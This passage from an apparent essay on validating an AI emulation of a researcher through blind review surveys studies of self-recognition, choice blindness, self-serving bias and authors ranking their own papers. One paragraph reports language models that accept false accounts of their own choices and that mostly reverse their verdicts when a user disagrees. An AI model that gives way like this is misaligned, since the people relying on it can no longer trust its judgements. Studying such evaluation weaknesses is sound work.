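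Two or three months later, the pianists took the test again on altered recordings. In one version, Repp and Knoblich gave all performances of an excerpt the same tempo and average loudness. In another, they also removed all variation in loudness. The ratings did not change significantly, so the fine timing of the notes and the way the pianists joined or separated them seem to have been enough for the pianists to recognise their own playing.

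The pianists were probably not remembering the recording session, because months of other practice had come between and they did as well on excerpts they had played in silence as on those they had heard. Repp and Knoblich think that a pianist who hears a piece simulates playing it and senses how well the sound fits. They also checked whether the pianists had simply picked the playing they liked best. Liking did bias the ratings, but self-recognition was clearer after Repp and Knoblich corrected for each performance's general appeal. Weaker pianists tended to confuse themselves with other weak pianists, not with the best ones.

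A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Pianists duet better when they play with themselves* (2007), pianists recorded one part of a duet and later played the other part along with recordings of themselves and of other people. They kept time better with their own recordings, and those who did so most accurately were also good at recognising which recordings were theirs.

Researchers may similarly anticipate the next step of an argument as they read and notice whether it follows. If so, the original researcher could tell that an answer to a novel problem isn't theirs without relying on memory, which is the ability the test needs. But a good emulation would produce the steps they anticipate. In *Self versus other in piano performance*, pianists judged whether two recordings of an excerpt were the same take or different takes. They were no better at this with their own playing than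 with other pianists', although they recognised their own playing at well above chance. A faithful emulation's answer would be something like another take by the same pianist, so the original might not be able to tell it from their own.

### Diaries and conversations

The evidence on written work is much thinner, and the closest experiments used diaries. In *The Accuracy of Autobiographical Memory* (Merckelbach, Wessel and Horselenberg, published online in 2009), ten volunteers wrote down events from their daily lives for a week. Four months later, they took a surprise test that mixed their original records with several kinds of false ones, and they commonly accepted false ones as their own memories. The study repeated a 1986 experiment by Barclay and Wellman, which had found the same.

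Conway, Collins and colleagues (1996), in *Recollections of true and false autobiographical memories*, got a more encouraging result, though from only two people. The two kept diaries of true and false events and thoughts for five months, and seven months later tried to tell the true entries from the false. They recognised most of the true ones. They could usually recollect the events, but the thoughts tended only to feel familiar. They had written the false entries too, so the study tested whether they remembered what had happened to them, not whether they recognised their own writing. Still, the difference between events and thoughts matters here because a researcher's work consists mostly of thoughts. The original researcher may find an old idea familiar without being able to say whether they had it, read it or heard it at a seminar.

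The wider literature on everyday memory is also inconsistent. Koriat and Goldsmith (1994) contrast a study by Wagenaar, who found about 96% retention of real-life events after two years, with Barclay's view that people transform, distort or forget most such memories. Part of the disagreement may come from how hard the tests were, since a false record of a party one never attended is much easier to reject than a true record with one detail changed. In a blind review the false items are the emulation's answers, which its builders have made as convincing as they can, so the more pessimistic results are probably the better guide.

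Psychologists have also tested how well people recognise things they said, for instance in Wagner's *Recognition of own and others' utterances in a natural conversation* (1984). Earlier experimenters generally found that people remember their own remarks better than the other party's. One team tested people on exact remarks from two-person conversations, paraphrases and new remarks, and generally could not replicate this finding. The team concluded, however, that people normally remember some of a conversation's wording as well as its meaning.

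Scientists also write most papers together. Calder (1984) confirmed in *Referencing and Bias in Social Interaction* that drawing people's attention to themselves can make them remember more of their own contributions to a joint task and take more responsibility for it. If the organisers use paragraphs from co-authored papers, the original may honestly claim a paragraph that a co-author wrote.

None of these experiments tested whether scientists can recognise paragraphs from their old papers, or programmers the code they wrote three years ago. Anyone predicting how well the imitated researcher would do has to extrapolate from experiments on diaries, voices and piano excerpts.

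### From piano excerpts to technical paragraphs

People probably recognise their own work more easily in longer samples. In *Learning Unfamiliar Voices*, Legge, Grosmann and Pieper (1984) played people recordings of strangers and later asked them to pick out the voice they had heard from each of several pairs. Listeners did better when the recordings lasted 60 seconds rather than 6, and when they had 5 voices to learn rather than 20. The comparison is loose because these were other people's voices. But a full page shows more of the choices that could identify a researcher than a three-sentence answer does, such as what they check first, which objections they answer and where they stop.

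Specialised content could make it easier or harder for researchers to recognise their own work. Repp and Knoblich's pianists recognised themselves more reliably than participants without special training did in earlier studies, and the experimenters attribute this to expertise, which builds a large and distinctive set of habits. An experienced researcher should have such habits too. How well a pianist already knew a piece mattered very little, which is encouraging for recognising one's own work on novel problems. But a researcher can often recognise an old paper of hers because hardly anyone else works on the topic, and that won't help her tell her work from an emulation's on the same topics.

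The effect of removing notation and wording depends on which cues the researcher relies on. The pianists still recognised their own playing without differences in tempo and loudness. In a handwriting experiment that Repp and Knoblich describe, people could identify their own writing from the path of a moving pen a week after producing it, but not after the experimenters removed the differences in speed. A neutral rewrite removes favourite phrases, symbols and sentence rhythms but keeps the choice and order of the arguments. Nobody knows whether a researcher can recognise her own work from that choice and order alone. If she can't, the test will give the same result as it would for a perfect emulation.

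Removing a cue can also help people recognise their own work. One pianist did badly on the first test but very well on the later ones, after the experimenters had evened out the loudness. She had played louder than everyone else, apparently without realising it, and disliked the sound when she heard it. Similarly, a researcher who doesn't realise how often she writes "it is easy to see that" could find her own paragraph easier to recognise after it has been rewritten.

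The time since writing may matter most, because it determines how much the original can still remember. The protocol's gap of some weeks is probably too short for the reference answers, which are memorable because they took effort, the questions were unfamiliar, and the original knew they were for a test. The diary volunteers accepted false records after four months, but they had written down ordinary events that took no effort to think of. After a year or more, few originals will remember much about writing a particular page, but they will also have changed, so they may reject an answer they wrote because it no longer sounds like them.

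## Choice blindness: defending positions one never took

A researcher who has forgotten writing a page has to judge whether it is hers from other evidence, including what people tell her. *Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's recorded choice or opinion for another. People who miss the swap often defend the substitute. If researchers are prone to this, the imitated researcher might sincerely defend an answer the emulation wrote, believing it to be her own.

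### Swapped faces

The term "choice blindness" comes from an experiment that Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

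Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. Even people with unlimited time to choose between two quite different faces noticed no more than 27%. After the experiment, the researchers explained the trick and let participants pick out any photographs they now suspected. With these later detections included, participants caught at most 26% of all the swaps.

People explained choices they hadn't made in much the same way as their real ones. Raters who didn't know which explanations were which found both kinds equally certain, detailed and emotional. Some explanations could only apply to the face the person had rejected. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose the woman in the photograph for her dark hair. Others could only apply to the real choice, as when someone praises a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face. So people sometimes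 kept their original reasons without noticing that the photograph no longer matched those reasons.

Psychologists call reasons *confabulated* when people sincerely invent them after the fact. Nisbett and Wilson had already found signs of confabulation in their 1977 study of identical products. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that when the products were four pairs of stockings, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position.

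That result shows a pattern across a group, but it can't show that any particular person's reason was false, since somebody may really have thought the last pair looked better. A swap can show that a person's reason was false, because the experimenter knows which face they chose. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote that no research programme had continued Nisbett and Wilson's work, although Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies. Johansson and colleagues introduced choice blindness to fill that gap.

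People also overestimate their ability to notice a secret swap. After the 2005 face experiment, Johansson and colleagues described an experiment with secret swaps to the participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them believed they would have spotted the change. The imitated researcher's assurance that they would notice at once if someone attributed to them something they never said is therefore weak evidence that they would.

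### Reversed opinions

Moral opinions should be harder to swap than choices between strangers' faces, which are a matter of taste and which few people care much about. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

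The experimenters had stuck a slip of paper over some of the statements on the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip came off and exposed the opposite statements beside the ratings participants had already given. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to. Participants then read three of their answers aloud, two of them reversed, and explained their views.

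Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, either immediately or when the experimenters later explained the trick. But 69% of them accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Raters who didn't know the original answers read the transcripts and estimated each person's opinions. For the accepted reversals, these estimates closely tracked the false ratings, in strength as well as direction.

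The more strongly participants agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to correct a reversal. Even so, when their original answer was at the very end of the scale, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. Almost nobody suspected a trick, and those who corrected an answer usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

### Whether the new opinions last

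Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether people return to their old view soon after defending a reversed answer. The 140 participants marked their agreement with 12 political proposals on a tablet, on a scale from 0 to 100. The software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only confirmed what the screen showed, and the other half also explained their reasons. The researchers asked about the same issues again a few minutes after the swap and once more about a week later.

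Participants accepted 52% of the false answers. When they rated those proposals again a few minutes later, 73% of their ratings were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original view, and 41% still were after a week. For proposals whose answers the software had not changed, the figures were 11% and 12%.

These figures exaggerate the effect of a swap, because people who accepted a false answer had usually been less sure of the original one. A fairer comparison also includes the swaps that people corrected, since the software chose at random which answers to move. By that comparison, a swap shifted opinions by about 13 points on the 100-point scale after a few minutes and still by about 5 points after a week.

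Explaining a false answer seems to strengthen it. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who gave reasons shifted about ten points more than those who only confirmed it. But the people who gave reasons also corrected slightly more of the false answers, and the two groups did not differ significantly across all the swaps. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same pattern. Preferences for faces seem to recover faster. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found that people liked a rejected face more just after a swap, but according to Strandberg and colleagues, this change was gone a week later.

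### Rejecting one's own argument

The experiments described so far made people accept something that wasn't theirs. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, also did the reverse and presented people's own arguments to them as somebody else's. This is closer to blind review, because the participants had to judge whether an argument was good.

In their first experiment, 237 people recruited online solved five short logic puzzles. Each was a syllogism with one premise left unstated, and participants chose which of five conclusions followed and wrote down why. They then saw each puzzle again, along with their earlier answer and an answer and argument supposedly given by another participant. They could keep their answer or change it.

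For one puzzle, the screen gave participants a false reminder of their own answer. It showed the right answer as theirs if they had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if they had been right. The "other participant's" answer and argument were their own, from a few minutes before.

When the researchers later explained the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. That figure is probably too high, since only about a third of those people could say which puzzle was involved. The other 47% had almost certainly missed it. Of these, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer the screen had attributed to them. The rejection rate was 66% when the argument supported a wrong answer and 41% when it supported the right one.

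The second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether participants did better simply because they were seeing the puzzle again. They first gave a quick, intuitive answer. Then they saw the puzzle a second time, wrote an argument for their answer and could change it. They judged the "other participant's" argument only after that. The results were almost the same as in the first experiment.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
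|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the trick | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument, among those who hadn't noticed | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when it supported the right answer | 41% | 43% |

Seeing the puzzle again did not help by itself. In the second experiment, 53% of the people who did not notice the trick answered correctly by intuition, 43% after writing an argument for their answer, and 64% after judging that argument believing it was a stranger's. When they wrote their arguments, they were no more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Trouche and colleagues conclude that people are lazy about checking their own arguments and more careful with other people's, especially when they disagree with the conclusion.

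The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of authorship, however, because the false reminder also changed what participants thought their own position was. Rejecting their own argument meant keeping the answer attributed to them, so some may have done it only out of loyalty to that answer. Loyalty alone wouldn't explain why participants rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, but it may explain some of the 41% who rejected a good argument of their own in favour of a wrong answer they had never given.

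In a blog post with the same title as the study, *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Neuroskeptic (2015) suggested a simpler explanation. The people who missed the trick tended to have done worse on the puzzles, so they may just not have been paying attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention would also explain why seeing the puzzle a second time didn't help them. It fits less well with their doing better when they judged the argument as somebody else's, unless seeing another person's answer made them concentrate.

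Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people rejected the outcome they wanted, with very high confidence, when they seemed to have reached it through a wrong action of their own. This changed their later preferences. A researcher might similarly reject her own conclusion if the steps leading to it no longer look like ones she would take.

### What this means for blind review

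If an organiser tells the original researcher that she wrote one of the emulation's arguments, she may defend it sincerely and fluently. This is one reason to withhold authorship labels. Even without labels, she may tick "I wrote this" on one of the emulation's answers and then stand by it because she thinks it is hers. Asking whether she stands by an answer before asking whether she wrote it reduces this risk, though she may still guess at the author as she reads.

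The swaps give the organisers another reason to discount her explanations, since she might have defended the opposite answer just as convincingly. If Strandberg and colleagues are right that explaining a view strengthens it, asking for reasons after every answer could also move her towards the emulation's positions during the test. It would be safer to collect the verdicts first, then ask her to explain a few of them.

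The opposite mistake is to reject an argument because it seems to be someone else's. Suppose the original believes every answer is a stranger's and rejects 41% of her own sound arguments, as the participants in the first logic experiment did. She would reject a perfect copy's sound arguments at the same rate and endorse only 59% of them. An organiser who expected nearly 100% would conclude that the copy was poor. The emulation's endorsement rate therefore means little until the organisers compare it with the rate for the original's own answers in the same mixed set.

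Even that comparison fails if she can tell which answers are hers, because she would then read them leniently and the emulation's strictly, apart from any habit of giving her own work higher marks. The emulation could lose endorsements even if its arguments were as good as hers.

Strict reading is useful, though, for checking whether an answer is right. The people who judged their own arguments believing they were a stranger's caught more of their errors than they had while writing. When testing for correctness, the organisers might therefore want the imitated researcher to suspect that someone else wrote every answer.

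Replacing the imitated person with an AI judge does not remove the problem. Wu showed 15 language models pairs of answers, asked which answer in each pair was better, and then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false account between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu had the models make their initial choice without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false accounts to accepting 52%. Most models also gave way under pressure. Among the 13 that Wu properly tested for this, the median model changed its verdict 91% of the time after a user disagreed and asked it to reconsider. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier.

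### Whether it would happen to a researcher

The participants in these experiments were passers-by, students and online workers judging faces, current affairs and logic puzzles. Researchers reading answers in their own specialism differ from them in several ways, most of which should make researchers harder to fool.

The largest is that blind review warns the reader. Participants in the face experiment had no reason to suspect a swap, and Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. The original knows that the emulation wrote some of the answers, so the 13% detection rate can't be used to estimate how often the original would be fooled. But a warning helps less on a novel problem. A person looking for a swapped face can compare it with the one they remember choosing, while the original can compare an answer only with the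 reference answer, which they may have forgotten.

People may also notice more swaps than they admit. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of 64 people across two experiments, since pupils widen when people are surprised. Participants' pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported them, and participants often failed to report swaps that they had noticed. Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people detect the swaps and conceal it, for example because they are embarrassed or think they pressed the wrong key. That seems too strong, because only 11 people in the first experiment had swaps that they never reported, even afterwards, and people's pupils can widen without them knowing why.

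If they are mostly right, blind review should suffer less from this problem, because the original has been asked for a verdict and has no reason to be polite. But a participant who goes along with an experimenter's mistake still gives a false answer, and an original could do the same when a trusted colleague says, "You wrote this one, remember?"

Knowing the subject helps, at least somewhat. In the two logic experiments, 64% and 61% of the people who solved the puzzle correctly said they had noticed the trick, compared with 41% and 30% of those who got it wrong. Strandberg and colleagues found that people were most likely to correct a false answer when their original opinion was both extreme and confident. In their second experiment, people who did better on a short test of analytical thinking also corrected more false answers, while people who were more involved in politics did not. Hall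 and colleagues had found some advantage for politically active people on current issues, but not on general principles.

An expert who has already worked out a question probably resembles the people who solved the puzzle. But on a novel problem, the imitated researcher has spent perhaps an afternoon and may not be very confident in their view, which puts them closer to the people who accepted the swaps.

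Grassi and colleagues found that the size of the difference between the two answers strongly affected their results, although Johansson and colleagues had found no difference between similar and dissimilar pairs of faces. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people caught 34% of the swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones. A good emulation's answers would differ only slightly from the original's, which would probably make a swap harder to notice.

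Wu's experiment on people used the most relevant material, text by AI systems. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each pair. Four times, the next page showed the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer explaining that people came to link the planet Venus with the Devil. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

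Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said so, and some justifications fitted the answer the person had really chosen. The participants also had little reason to care about the answers. A scientist whose reputation depends on an argument would probably read it more carefully, but nobody has shown how much that helps. Higher stakes may not help much, since *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that young people were no better at detecting swaps when the choice concerned them personally.

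Participants in the logic experiments were paid 70 cents for about ten minutes' work, and they judged arguments they had written only minutes before. In a blind review, the researcher being imitated would have much more reason to care, but would remember much less because weeks would pass between writing and judging.

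## Bias in grading work believed to be one's own

In the logic experiments, people judged an argument differently when they thought it was a stranger's. A researcher reading a mixed set of answers will also guess who wrote each one, and her guesses can affect her marks. Three biases are relevant, and they don't all shift marks in the same direction.

*Self-serving bias* is the tendency to rate one's own work too highly. *Egocentric bias* is the tendency to judge all work by one's own way of working. For example, a researcher who always starts by looking for a confound may mark down a sound answer that starts with a theorem, whoever wrote it. *AI-label bias* is the tendency to mark work down because one believes an AI system made it.

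| Bias | What sets it off | Effect on the emulation's marks | Does hiding the author help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-serving | She thinks the answer is hers | Raises the answers she mistakes for her own, while the others lose ground to hers | Yes, if she can't guess |
| Egocentric | The answer goes about things as she would | Raises good imitations, even wrong ones, and lowers better answers that use unfamiliar methods | No |
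| AI-label | She thinks a machine wrote the answer | Lowers the answers she spots, and also any of her own that she mistakes for the machine's | Yes, if she can't guess |

Suppose the invented researcher marks answers out of ten, adding s points to any answer she believes is her own and subtracting m points from any she believes is the machine's. If the two sets are equally good, her own answers still score higher on average by (c − e)(s + m), where c is the share of her own answers that she claims and e is the share of the emulation's answers that she claims. Suppose s and m are one point each, and the other figures are the invented ones from the earlier example about forgetting. If she remembers writing 80% of her answers, she claims 92% of her own and 50% of the emulation's, and the emulation scores 0.84 points lower. If she remembers none, she claims 60% and 50%, and the same bias produces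 a gap of only 0.2 points.

Egocentric bias depends on the answer itself, so hiding the author can't reduce it. The bias helps if the organisers want to know how closely the emulation resembles the researcher, because she prefers her own way of working. If they want to know whether its answers are right, the same preference will lead her to overlook familiar mistakes.

### How far people overrate their own work

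In *The Totalitarian Ego*, Greenwald (1980) compared the self to a historian who fabricates and revises the record. He described three biases: people see themselves as more central to events than they are, take credit for successes but deny responsibility for failures (which he called "beneffectance"), and resist changing their beliefs.

In one experiment he describes, people believed they were doing a tracking task with a partner, and learned only how well the team had done. They took credit for good scores and gave the partner most of the blame for poor ones. When the team's score was average, they tended to assume they had done better than average and the partner worse.

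The researcher being imitated may recognize herself in the emulation's good answers but think "I would never say that" when she reads its bad ones. She would have made some of those mistakes herself, so the emulation would lose marks for imitating her accurately.

In another experiment in Greenwald's review, the experimenters told some people the right answers to two-choice questions, then asked how confident they would have been in those answers without being told. Their estimates were much too high compared with those of people who answered unaided. An original who has just read a convincing answer may similarly overestimate how close she already was to it when she judges whether "I would have said this". This bias would help the emulation most on questions where it had an idea she lacked.

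People tend to cling to their existing beliefs, which works against the emulation whenever it disagrees with the researcher. Greenwald reports that people's prior opinions predict their reaction to a persuasive message better than the message's position or what they remember of it. His data also showed that psychologists were strongly inclined to disregard results that contradicted their hypotheses.

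Greenwald says more about the direction of these biases than about their size. Zell and Krizan (2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of the link between self-ratings and performance, covering abilities from sport to medical skills. They found an average correlation of 0.29, so self-ratings account for only about 8% of the variation in performance. People judged themselves more accurately on specific abilities than on broad ones, and on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that they would be less accurate on novel problems. But these studies mostly asked whether people know how they compare with others, whereas the person being imitated would compare two answers to one question.

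People also put a higher value on things they made themselves. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) called this the "IKEA effect". In one of their experiments, people who had assembled a plain storage box bid 78 cents for it on average, while people who received the same box already assembled bid 48 cents. In another, people valued their own amateur origami at 23 cents, while others would pay 5 cents for it and 27 cents for an expert's. The effect disappeared when people failed to finish what they were making.

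The imitated researcher spends an afternoon on each reference answer and no effort on the emulation's, so the IKEA effect should bias her toward her own. It could also bias her toward the emulation's if she spent months correcting its drafts and now sees the emulation as something she built.

The best figures on researchers come from NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked researchers who submitted papers in 2021 to estimate each paper's chance of acceptance. The question included the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, about 21%. The median estimate was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of papers. More than one estimate in twenty was 100%. Estimates up to 35% were quite accurate, but above that level, papers with higher estimates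 were no more likely to be accepted.

Experience did not remove this bias. Rastogi and colleagues scored each prediction by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower scores are better. Anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Senior authors, whom the conference invited to oversee other reviewers, averaged 0.33, and those it invited as ordinary reviewers averaged 0.36.

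These authors were predicting what reviewers would do, so some may have misjudged the reviewers rather than the paper. The organisers also had answers for only about a quarter of the author–paper pairs, and some authors may have exaggerated for fear that their answers would leak. An older survey of a small engineering education conference avoids the first problem because it asked authors to rate their own paper. Rastogi and colleagues report that 75% of those authors rated their paper above the reviewers' average.

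### Why ranking can be sounder than scoring

An author who overrates all their papers can still know which is best. Suppose the author's private score for each paper is its real merit, plus a fixed amount of inflation, plus some noise. The inflation raises every score equally, so it doesn't change how the author ranks the papers.

*You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (Su, 2022) builds on this idea to correct review scores. Under its *isotonic mechanism*, authors who submit several papers rank them from best to worst. The organisers then replace the reviewers' scores, y, with the closest scores, r, that respect the author's order. They choose r to minimise the sum of (yᵢ − rᵢ)², subject to r never rising as one goes down the author's list.

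Suppose reviewers give an author's four papers scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author ranks the third paper above the second. Those two scores conflict with the ranking, so each is replaced by the average of the two, and the new scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. If the author calls all four papers equally good, the scores stay the same.

Su proved that under certain conditions authors do best by ranking their own papers honestly. *From Authors to Reviewers* (2025), a published response, objects that real conferences don't meet those conditions, because authors submit every year and can experiment with different ranking strategies. It proposes instead using reviewers' rankings of the papers they read.

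Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, tested whether authors' rankings of their own papers contain useful information. They collected rankings of 2,592 papers from 1,342 authors at ICML, another of the main machine learning conferences, and promised that the rankings would not affect decisions. For each paper, they picked one review score at random, used the rankings to adjust it, and checked whether it had moved closer to the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

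Some of that gain would probably come from any ranking, even a random one, because the mechanism averages scores that conflict with the ranking. Averaging noisy scores brings them closer to the truth when the papers differ little in quality. Better evidence that authors know something is that their top-ranked papers scored higher than their bottom-ranked ones, 4.80 to 4.50 on a ten-point scale. The gap is small, and for 42% of authors, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as the highest-ranked. On average, authors had put the chance of this at 37%, a far more accurate forecast than the NeurIPS authors made about acceptance.

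Authors' rankings also helped predict which papers would attract more citations. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, followed 1,527 of the papers for 16 months. Among accepted papers, authors' top choices averaged 27 citations and their bottom choices 14. Among rejected papers, the averages were 12 and 6. Reviewers' scores separated the well-cited papers from the others less clearly. The most-cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice, but its reviewers scored it below the authors' other submissions.

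A few very successful papers account for much of this gap. Accepted papers got a median of 8 citations if their authors ranked them top and 6 if they ranked them bottom. Authors may also work harder to promote their favourites, although the gap remained when Su and colleagues excluded self-citations. Citations measure influence, not correctness, so the result is most relevant to an emulation's taste in problems.

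Rastogi and colleagues have a more basic objection. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers, they disagreed 32% of the time, about as often as authors' rankings disagreed with the conference's decisions (34%). If people who know the work equally well disagree this often, it is hard to treat any author's ranking as the truth. However, a ranking can improve on noisy reviews without being the truth. And an organiser who wants to know what work the imitated researcher stands by needs her own opinion, even if her co-authors disagree with it.

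Rankings have a more serious problem in a blind review that mixes an original's answers with the machine's. She may overrate the answers she takes for hers and underrate those she takes for the machine's, and ranking the whole set would preserve that difference. The inflation cancels only among answers she attributes to the same author, as it did in Su's study, where researchers ranked only their own papers. Ranking also can't reveal whether the whole set is poor, since one answer will come first even if all are bad. Asking her to rank the answers and also say which she would stand by would show both their relative order and whether she finds any of them acceptable.

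### When writers found out they had preferred the machine

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* is the source of the earlier finding that experts often prefer a fine-tuned model's imitations of an author to people's. The 28 writers who took part, nearly all with or working towards a master's degree in creative writing, both wrote imitations and judged them. They did not know that any passage came from an AI system, and they never judged their own imitations. By majority vote, they preferred the human version in 82.7% of pairs when the model had only a prompt to work from, and the AI's version in 62% after the model was fine-tuned. They chose the human version as closer to the author's style 72% of the time before fine-tuning, and the AI's version 81% of the time after it.

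A few weeks later, 21 of the writers took part in hour-long interviews. Beforehand, the researchers sent each of them 15 pairs of passages with the judges' reasons. In ten pairs, another judge had preferred the AI's version to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had preferred the AI's version to another person's.

Many of the writers were upset. One was "pretty horrified" and had thought they were better at spotting AI writing. Another was more disappointed to have picked the AI than to find that other people had. Some doubted their own criteria, including one who admitted looking mostly for readability and perhaps choosing the easier passage over the more original one. Others kept their verdict but explained it by saying that a model trained on an author's complete works was bound to pick up the patterns. Several placed the value of writing in the writer's effort, intention and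 experience rather than in the text.

The interviews show how experts revise their judgements, but they can't measure AI-label bias. The researchers did not ask the writers to judge the passages again, so nobody knows how many verdicts would have changed. They also chose only pairs that the AI had won, so every writer saw a series of losses. The writers may have reacted as much to losing as to the winner being an AI.

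The researchers hid the source of the passages because earlier work had found people biased about AI writing. They also cite a study in which knowledge workers consistently gave an AI system less credit than a human partner for equivalent contributions to a piece of writing. That study measured credit, not quality, but the person being imitated may well confuse the two when deciding whether to stand by an answer.

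For blind review, this is a reason to record all the original's verdicts before telling her anything. If she learns halfway through that she has endorsed several of the emulation's answers, she may mark the rest more harshly, or lose confidence in her judgement as some of the writers did.

It is less clear what to do when the researcher wants to change a verdict after the organisers reveal who wrote each answer. She may be biased against the machine, or she may have read the answer more closely and found a real error. A colleague who doesn't know who wrote the answer can check for an error, but not whether anyone struggled to reach the answer or whether there is understanding behind it. The researcher may be right that these matter to what research is for, but a blind verdict can't include them because they concern the author and not the work.

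### An original with something to gain or lose

The imitated researcher may have a stake in the result. She might receive a share of the fees whenever someone consults the emulation, or fear that her employer will need her less once it works. One of the writers called AI a threat to their ability to earn a living from their craft. Pride can also bias her grading either way, since she may be flattered to be thought worth copying or impossible to copy.

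Money seems to affect how people rate work they have an interest in. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* cites a survey in which 432 laypeople rated their own AI-generated art more highly than other people's, especially when money was at stake. In the ICML survey, 59.4% of authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted towards decisions, so about four in ten might not. Su and colleagues give examples of how rankings could be skewed, such as a professor ranking a student's paper too high to help the student find a job.

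ICML adopted self-rankings for its 2026 conference, but it uses them only to flag papers whose reviews may need another look, according to Su and Su in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, learn when the authors' ranking and the reviews differ a lot, but not in which direction, so an author has little to gain from a dishonest ranking.

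Blind review protects better against a researcher who wants her emulation to fail than against one who wants it to pass. If she wants it to fail but can't tell which answers it wrote, she can only reject answers in general. That lowers the endorsement rate for her own answers just as much, so the organisers find no difference between the two rates. If she wants it to pass, she doesn't need to know who wrote what, because the two rates will still match if she endorses everything or ticks boxes at random.

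She can also bias the result while writing her reference answers. If she wants the emulation to pass, she can keep them short and conventional, so that they are easy to match. If she wants it to fail, she can include an odd example or an unusual order of steps, and use it to recognize her own answers when she judges.

Paying her for each correct attribution would help with recognition if the fee were large enough, compared with her stake, to give her a reason to try. The organisers can check her attributions against the key, but they can't check her endorsements in the same way, since only she knows whether she stands by an answer. To test how carefully and honestly she endorses answers, they can include some with known errors. If she endorses those as readily as the rest, she is either not reading carefully or not answering honestly, and her approval of the emulation's answers is very weak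 evidence.

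## Errors the original and the emulation share

Planted errors can show whether the original reads carefully. But even a careful reader misses mistakes she would have made herself, and an emulation that learned from her work will probably make many of them. A *shared error* is a mistake the emulation makes because the original makes it too.

### How an emulation inherits mistakes

A researcher's papers contain her mistakes as well as her insights, and nothing in the text marks which is which. The invented researcher still teaches her flawed proof about the monitoring method, so its false assumption that two quantities are independent probably appears in her lecture notes and emails too. A model that learns from these documents may assume independence in similar situations, including new problems. When she reads the result, the step will look right to her because she makes the same assumption.

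An emulation is more likely to reproduce the researcher's false beliefs than her careless slips. A sign error she makes when tired appears on one page and not on the next, so a model learns little from it, and she would probably catch it on rereading. A mistake that comes from a false belief recurs throughout her work, so a model learns it easily, and she won't catch it on rereading while she still holds the belief. Things she never thinks to check carry over in the same way. If she never checks in her papers whether prompt length explains a result, the emulation may not check either, and she won't notice the omission.

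Training the emulation on the researcher's own ratings, as in *TIGER*, can make the problem of shared errors worse, because the training discourages only the mistakes she notices.

### A worked example

Suppose the test has 100 problems with definite answers. The original researcher would get 20 of them wrong. The emulation gets 25 wrong, 15 of them by making the same mistake she would. When she reviews the emulation's answers, she catches 80% of the 10 errors she doesn't share, but only 10% of the 15 she does. An outside reviewer catches 60% of all 25 errors and never rejects a right answer.

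| | Problems | Answers the original rejects | Answers the outside reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the emulation is right | 5 | Up to 5 | 0 |
| Only the emulation is wrong | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Both make the same mistake | 15 | 1.5 | 9 |

On average, the original catches 9.5 of the 25 errors and the outside reviewer catches 15, even though the reviewer is worse at spotting the errors the original would never make.

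The original may also reject the emulation's answers to the five problems where only the emulation is right, because she believes a wrong answer to each. If she rejects all five, she rejects 14.5 answers altogether, and about a third of them are right.

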